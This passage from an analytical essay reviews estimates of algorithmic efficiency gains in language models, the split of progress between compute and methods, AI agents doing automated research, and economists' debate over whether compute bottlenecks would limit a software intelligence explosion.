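where $k$ is the benefit from extra compute and $b$ is the quality of the methods. To estimate $k$, they needed models that had the same training recipe but different amounts of compute. They had enough data for only three families, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each. The average $k$ was 0.168. Among leading models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of

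$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6.$$

The estimate depends heavily on the choice of model family. The first Llama models give 5× a year, Llama 2 gives 4× and Llama 3.1 gives 20×. The Llama 3.1 models gained less from extra compute, so methods account for more of the overall progress in the equation. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to leave it out. Their full range is 1× to 50×, so whether methods appear to have contributed almost nothing or most of the progress depends on a dozen models from one company.

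The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of several capability levels, Aaron Scher fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for reaching that level with the least compute. The median reduction across levels was 16× a year, and a weighted average gave about 60×.

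Catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier, because followers know that the goal is achievable and can train on the outputs of the models they are trying to match. Scher's results are also very noisy, with rates at individual levels ranging from about 2× to 30,000× a year. At the level with the highest rate, Grok 3 was the first model to qualify, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less estimated compute. As Scher points out, algorithms did not become ten times more efficient in that week. When he dropped Grok 3 and one large Llama model, the average fell to 44× but the median stayed at 16×.

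| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models, many benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× |

The last range is for Scher's overall guess of 20×, which also takes other studies into account. The range for pretraining comes from a later calculation with updated data.

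Some of the catch-up gain also comes from moving compute from training to use. Scher compares two Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The later one did better with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a reduction of roughly 40× a year. But it writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, so it takes more compute to run than the older, larger model.

*The Price of Progress*, another paper by Gundlach and colleagues, also estimates efficiency gains at about 3× a year, but bases this on the price of using models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cautions against being reassured by such agreement, because the figures measure different things.

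### Dividing the credit

The compute behind frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency improves by a factor $g$ each year, effective compute grows by a factor of $5g$. The two factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and compute's share of the progress is

$$\frac{\ln 5}{\ln 5 + \ln g}.$$

| Yearly efficiency gain | Growth in effective compute | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
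| 3× | 15× | 59% |
| 6× | 30× | 47% |
| 16× | 80× | 37% |
| 60× | 300× | 28% |

The middle of this table fits another result from Ho and colleagues. They found that frontier capability rose by 0.55 points a year on their scale, and that better methods would have added about 0.3 points a year with compute held fixed. That leaves slightly less than half of the gain for compute.

The bottom two rows use catch-up rates, so they don't measure compute's share of progress at the frontier. A follower that trains on a leading model's answers benefits from the leader's compute, but the calculation counts all of that benefit as better methods. Even without those rows, the range of 1× to 50× means compute's share could be anywhere from 29% to 100%.

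Better data could narrow this range. A harder problem is that the formula assumes the efficiency gain doesn't depend on compute.

### Small improvements and two large ones

A threefold gain each year adds up to an enormous total. The 2024 estimate implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the changes responsible. They started with a modern Transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed:

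| Modern component | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight | 1.67× |
| A newer way of encoding word order | 1.44× |
| A newer activation function | 1.17× |
| A newer schedule for the learning rate | Under 1.05× |

Multiplying these gains together can overstate their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues put back four older components at once, the loss was 1.33×, compared with the 3.55× expected from multiplying the individual results. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

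They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that was the leading type of language model before Transformers. At this small scale, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. Including other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, brought the total to about 76×, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

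The researchers then trained both types of network at a range of sizes. The 7.9× gain was at a loss of 5.3, where the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 200. At a loss of 4.4, or about 1 in 80, the gain was 29×. Error fell with compute at an exponent of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. In the formula for $f(C)$, these exponents make the gain proportional to $C^{0.28}$, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

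Most of the small improvements, by contrast, save about the same proportion of compute at any size. A Transformer with the four older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093.

Gundlach and colleagues identified one other scale-dependent change, in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. The scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 put most of it into the model, so a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, each to about 3.2 times its previous level for the same increase in compute. This is known as Chinchilla scaling. The two methods differ little on the compute budgets that Kaplan and colleagues tested, but choosing the wrong one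 wastes more compute on larger budgets.

To estimate the total gain by 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their estimate of the budget for a notable model that year:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they could account for | 2.6× | 12% |
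| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the explained gain. The total explained gain is still 6.5 times smaller than the original estimate of 22,000×. Better data, better tokenizers and many small improvements could make up the difference, or the original estimate could be too high.

### Why some progress belongs to both

Because the benefit of these changes depends on scale, the share of progress credited to ideas rather than compute changes as models grow. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and its advantage over the LSTM has presumably grown since then because developers have trained larger models, even in years when nobody changed the architecture.

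Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in compute, which grows 4.1-fold a year. Their efficiency gain grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2× relative to ordinary Transformers. With the LSTM as the baseline, the formula for dividing the credit would attribute about 26% of the progress to better methods, even though the methods never changed.

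Researchers had met a similar problem in computer vision. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that the split between compute and algorithms depends on the level of performance chosen. Early methods can reach an easy target with more compute, so better algorithms look less important. But they might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target, in which case nearly all the progress is attributed to algorithms.

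Much of the progress can't be credited to ideas or compute alone, because the Transformer's advantage depended on both. With only $10^{16}$ FLOP, a developer would have gained about 20× from all the algorithmic progress that Gundlach and colleagues could measure, less than the 32× they expect from Moore's law over ten years. But a developer who kept using LSTMs would have needed 352 times as much compute to match the Transformers of 2023. At fivefold growth a year, compute takes about 3.6 years to increase that much.

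The result fits Sutton's advice to prefer methods that can use more compute, but it gives less support to the claim that a simple loop needs no new ideas. Running the loop on a better architecture could matter more than several years of growth in its compute, and the advantage would increase with more compute.

Scale-dependence is also one reason a search that relies on small tests can choose the wrong innovations. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

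### A long extrapolation from small models

Gundlach and colleagues' largest Transformer had 29 million weights, and their final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. They trained on 40 tokens of text per weight, so the largest run used roughly $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. The estimate for 2023 extends the trend to budgets about 65,000 times larger.

Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain over that distance. The researchers varied the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the fitted losses at $10^{16}$ FLOP the same, and the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The top of this range would account for all of the 22,000×. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain in every version, so that finding is more certain than the size of the total gain.

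The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, while few have published on scaling up LSTMs. With equally careful tuning, the LSTM's error might have fallen faster. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models, though, that also found a steeper trend for Transformers. The Chinchilla figure has a different weakness. It assumes that developers followed Kaplan's recipe before 2022, and for many models nobody knows what recipe they used.

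### Better text

These experiments kept the training text the same, so they leave out gains from better data, which may be the largest source of efficiency gains. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, compares Qwen3 with Llama 2. Qwen3's developers trained it on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages with little filtering. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark tests that. Part of Qwen3's apparent efficiency therefore comes from using its training compute on the abilities that benchmarks measure.

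Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose a publicly documented model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models by pairing recipes and texts from different years, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP per model, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text improved results as much as a 12× increase in compute would have, and newer recipes as much as a 3.7× increase.

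The two gains overlap. Multiplying them gives 44×, but the combined improvement from 2019 to 2025 was 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. Patel and Han call the two effects mostly independent because adding them predicts most of the variation in benchmark scores. That can be true even though the compute savings don't multiply.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. Much of it made larger training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable, and small experiments don't show that benefit. Careful filtering of text may also matter less for large models, which need more text and have room to learn from lower-quality text. Nearly all the text collections were selections from the same archive of web pages, so further filtering has limits. Synthetic text might avoid those limits, but they didn't test it.

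A related method is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original BERT model's performance and took about 3% of the compute to train. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold only if one leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Distillation makes it much easier to catch up with an existing model, but it can't explain how the first model reached that performance.

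### Differences between developers

If methods matter, some developers should get better results than others from the same amount of compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tests this on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to the model's training compute, release period and developer.

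Across models, compute explained 32% of the variation in performance and the developer explained 14%. Another 47% came from differences between individual models that these factors did not explain. Even among one major developer's models, those at the 90th percentile for efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th.

Developers differed by a similar amount. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's used it only 2.3 times as efficiently. Microsoft makes the Phi models, which Epoch AI cites as an example of what synthetic data can do, so some of Microsoft's advantage may come from training data aimed at this kind of test.

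At the frontier, compute looked far more important and accounted for 80–90% of performance. The reason is partly that compute varied so much more than methods did. Between Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and GPT-4.5, the best of the last, it grew by a factor of about 5,000. The score rose from 30% to 85%, or by 2.5 on the log-odds scale that Mertens and colleagues used:

| Source of the change | Effect on log-odds |
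|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Methods shared across the field | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Differences between individual models | −1.3 |

Compute alone accounts for more than 100% of the improvement. The negative figure means that GPT-4.5 was less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's.

The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is probably too high, though. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. Epoch AI's highest figures for the number of chips and the length of the run give only $1.4 \times 10^{27}$, even at the chips' peak rate. If the true figure was $5 \times 10^{26}$, the same as for Grok 4, and the other estimates stayed the same, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.2 but would still be the largest. Mertens and colleagues also got similar results when they removed all models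 whose compute figures came from the same outside source.

### After pretraining

Using GPT-4.5 as the endpoint also favors the view that compute drives progress, because its successor, GPT-5, probably used less training compute, according to Epoch AI, yet scored higher. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, a difference of about a year of normal progress at the frontier. With $k = 0.168$, getting that gain from compute alone would have taken about 28 times as much.

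Much of the improvement probably came from training after pretraining, especially reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length before answering. Mertens and colleagues left ten reasoning models out of their main analysis because they had no figures for the compute these models use while answering. When they added them back, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor.

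Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models brought a gain of about 10× on science and mathematics benchmarks, while using much more computation per answer. Developers publish too little about the compute they use after pretraining for anyone to estimate a yearly trend. Ho's best guess, including this stage, is that efficiency improves about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. If compute grows fivefold a year, a 10× efficiency gain would put compute's share of progress at 41%.

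GPT-5 is good evidence that a better model doesn't always need a larger training run. It is weaker evidence that progress needs little compute, because the compute figure for a final training run leaves out the compute used for experiments and synthetic data. GPT-5 may also have learned from the outputs of larger models, in which case the compute used to train those models contributed to its success.

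There seem to be no public estimates of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026. Without such estimates or figures from the developers, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-5 was an exception or the start of a period in which methods matter more than the size of the training run.

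## How fast automated AI research can go with limited compute

AI companies now use agents for part of their research. The agents propose changes to an AI system, run experiments and keep the changes that score well. This is the closest thing to a real test of how quickly a search loop can improve AI.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a small public version called autoresearch in 2026. An agent edits one file of code that trains a small language model on a single GPU, and one number measures the result. Every experiment has the same time limit of about five minutes, so the agent can run about 12 an hour, or 100 overnight. On an H100 running at its peak rate, those 100 experiments would use about $3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of Grok 4's training compute.

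The five-minute limit on training makes experiments comparable whatever the agent changes. But the search finds the best model for that time limit on one particular chip, and many changes that help small models don't help large ones.

### Fifty-two times faster on one task

Anthropic tests each new Claude model in a similar way. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

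Anthropic warns that this isn't a real-world training speedup, because the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all had the same task.

Even a real speedup of this size on one task could do little for research as a whole. If a task takes up a fraction $p$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

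$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

By Amdahl's law, the speedup from accelerating one task is limited by the time the rest of the process takes. If the task takes half of the total time, making it 52 times faster makes the whole process 1.96 times faster, and making it instantaneous would make the process only twice as fast. For the same reason, AlphaEvolve's faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

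Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, where Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026. Engineers merge eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

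### Experiments that agents design themselves

Anthropic also gave a group of agents the open research problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

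The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. So this is good evidence that agents can search quickly when experiments are small and easy to score, but weaker evidence that they can improve frontier models this way.

Choosing what to work on seems harder to automate. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

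More compute may not help agents for long. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which METR, which measures what AI agents can do, had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each further 1% of speed, but their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are only suggestive.

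### A ceiling on the pace of research

Suppose agents could do everything human researchers do. A company could then run millions of them, but they would have to share a limited amount of compute for experiments. Economists often describe this kind of situation with the production function

$$Y = \left(\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

Here $Y$ is the pace of progress in AI software, $K$ is the compute for experiments, and $L$ is research labour from people or AI systems. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight on compute, and $\rho$ measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other.

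Let all three quantities start at 1, keep $K$ there, and let $L$ grow without limit. If $\rho$ is negative, $L^\rho$ shrinks to zero and $Y$ approaches $\alpha^{1/\rho}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\rho = -0.4$, that is $0.5^{-2.5}$, or about 5.7. An unlimited supply of researchers would make progress only 5.7 times faster. If $\rho$ is zero, the function becomes $K^\alpha L^{1-\alpha}$, which has no ceiling, and there is none for positive values either. The table shows the pace of progress for $\alpha = 0.5$ and fixed compute:

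| Research labour | $\rho = -0.4$ | $\rho = -0.2$ | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 100× | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 | 17 |
| 1,000× | 4.9 | 10 | 32 | 96 |
| 1 million× | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 | 42,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No limit | No limit |

The ceiling limits how fast progress can go, not how far. If algorithms now become three times more efficient each year, a pace 5.7 times faster would make them about 500 times more efficient in a year. That assumes ideas don't get harder to find. If they do, the pace will fall again once extra labour can't raise it any further.

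### The dispute over when compute binds

Researchers at Epoch AI have used this function to argue against a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without new hardware. They cite an estimate from US manufacturing that corresponds to $\rho = -0.4$. With that value, they say, the acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. They say they know of no good estimate for AI research itself.

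Tom Davidson replies to them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He isn't sure how they got the tenfold figure, and he thinks $\rho$ is most likely between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. He has several reasons:

- Economic estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two. An intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten.
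- They measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company.
- Over longer periods, firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have, and estimates of $\rho$ get closer to zero. AI researchers that think quickly might reorganise their work in days.
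- Researchers can choose between several routes to better AI, including smaller experiments and better software around existing models. They only need one route that doesn't require much compute.

Davidson also argues that the ceilings are implausibly low. Published estimates of $\rho$ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a maximum pace between roughly 2 and 100 times today's. He finds anything below 10 hard to believe, because superhuman researchers could save a lot of compute by designing better experiments and stopping bad ones early. His view is an informed guess based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could disagree.

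Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments rather than compute as such. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so this input to research can grow even if the number of chips doesn't. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and that better algorithms don't provide more of those. Davidson replies that the world can run fewer of these large experiments than it could ten years ago, because training runs have grown much faster than the supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

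That is a good reply to the claim that near-frontier experiments are a strict bottleneck. It is weaker evidence about a future with fixed compute, because the companies' research staff and total compute were growing rapidly during those years. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments also suggest that much of the progress came from methods that help only in larger training runs.

If Davidson's range for $\rho$ is right, compute would seriously limit the pace of research only after labour had grown a lot. With 100 times as much labour, research would go 6 times as fast as today at $\rho = -0.2$ and 10 times as fast at $\rho = 0$, a fairly small difference. With a million times as much labour, it would go 24 times as fast at $\rho = -0.2$ and 1,000 times as fast at $\rho = 0$. Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%. He defines this as at least a 100,000-fold increase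 in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware.

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a 100,000-fold gain takes about ten and a half years at the current pace. That much progress cannot happen in one year if research can speed up by at most 5.7 times. At $\rho = -0.2$ it could, but it would take about a thousand times as much research labour, or more as ideas get harder to find. If efficiency already improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the same gain is only five years of progress, which would just fit into one year even under the 5.7-fold limit. The disagreement is therefore partly about how fast algorithms are improving now.

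### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace researchers with compute, using the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$. If $\sigma$ is below 1, compute and labour are complements, and a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on the speed of research, however much labour is added. There is no such ceiling when $\sigma$ is above 1, because the two are then substitutes.

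Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during that period. If a company chooses its inputs to keep costs down, then

$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{research compute}}{\text{staff}}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{\text{wage}}{\text{price of compute}}\right) + \text{constant}.$$

$\sigma$ measures how strongly companies moved towards compute as its relative price fell. The estimate was 2.58, so when wages doubled relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose about sixfold. On this evidence, compute and labour are strong substitutes.

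Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. In their second model, researchers need near-frontier experiments, and how many they can run depends on research compute divided by the compute needed to train a frontier model. Chips got cheaper, but frontier models grew so much that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that researchers couldn't do without these experiments. The second model's estimate of $\sigma$ was −0.10. In theory $\sigma$ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they get more experiments.

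The two results conflict because the models make different assumptions about what researchers need. Which model is more accurate depends on whether small experiments predict large ones. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that they often don't for language models, which favours the second model. Jones found that results on small Hex boards predicted results on larger ones well, which favours the first.

The data are too weak to settle the question. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although Davidson thinks that number has fallen. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

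The first estimate is also less certain than it looks. When they calculated the price of compute differently, the estimate fell to 0.89, just inside the range for complements. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the ceiling would then be about 300 times today's pace, too high to matter much at first.

### Without a ceiling, progress can still slow down

A loop with no ceiling speeds up only if its improvements outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ones. Whitfill and Wu write the rate of improvement in algorithmic efficiency, $A$, as

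$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F^{\lambda},$$

where $F$ is research effort, given by the production function above. The exponent $\phi$ captures how past progress affects the difficulty of finding new ideas, $\lambda$ allows for wasted effort when many researchers work in parallel, and $\theta$ is a constant.

Once AI systems can do all the labour, doubling $A$ lets a company run twice as many of them on the same chips. If $\rho = 0$, research effort then grows in proportion to $A^{1-\alpha}$. Substituting this into the equation shows that the growth rate of $A$ rises over time only if

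$$(1-\alpha)\,\frac{\lambda}{1-\phi} > 1.$$

The fraction $\lambda/(1-\phi)$ is the return to research. During steady progress, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill, gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the left side of the condition would be between 0.6 and 0.95, so progress would slow down. A summary posted with their essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute a weight of about two thirds, which would multiply the return by about one third and also put the left side below 1.

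Davidson, by contrast, thinks the returns look comfortably high enough if $\rho = 0$. Much of the difference may come from smarter AI, because the calculation above counts only extra copies of the same system. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two effects separately. Greater efficiency allows more AI research per unit of compute, while greater capability reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. Capability matters because research needs all its tasks done, and extra copies can't make up for a task that none of them can do. But the model leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments, so it doesn't resolve the dispute.

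If $\rho$ is negative, research effort has a ceiling, and the growth rate can keep rising only if $\phi$ is above 1. But if $\phi$ is above 1, human researchers alone could produce an intelligence explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

### Whether the loop is speeding up yet

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to estimate $\rho$. They ask how much a better model raises research effort, and whether that extra effort is enough to produce an equally large improvement in the next model. They measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their calculation has three steps:

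1. A model that scores one point higher raises research effort by some percentage, which is the unknown.
2. A 1% increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. This follows from their assumption that both have been growing about threefold a year.
3. A 1% increase in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the next model's score, judging by how scores have risen with training compute.

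One point has to raise research effort by about 15% to produce another, since $15 \times 0.065$ is roughly 1. If it raised effort by more than that, progress would speed up without extra people or chips.

Their rough estimate is that each point actually raises engineers' productivity by 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If AI now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, productivity grew by a factor of $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$ per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain in productivity.

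This calculation is very sensitive to its inputs. With Ho's guess of tenfold algorithmic progress a year, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a 9% gain per point would exceed it. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and that figure measures people's output rather than total research effort. If labour accounts for a third of that effort and experiments for the rest, the gain per point is only about 3%.

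The average could also hide a recent change. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each extra point to be growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests OpenAI finds the agents useful, but it doesn't show how much faster the company's research has become.

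Fixed compute could still stop an acceleration that had begun. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability, $C$, depends on algorithmic quality, $A$, and training compute, $T$:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T.$$

If $T$ is 100, raising $A$ from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising $A$ above 100 adds nothing until the company gets more compute. Gundlach and colleagues' results are some evidence for this limit, but developers may have found methods that need large training runs because they expected to have the compute for them. Researchers with a fixed budget would have more reason to look for methods that work within it.

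An acceleration might also be narrow. AI systems could get much better at tasks with quick, reliable scores, such as making training code faster, without improving as much at others. Some of those gains would soon run out. For example, if a chip uses half its capacity for useful work, better code can at most double its output. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though a narrow system might discover a way of learning that also helps with other tasks.
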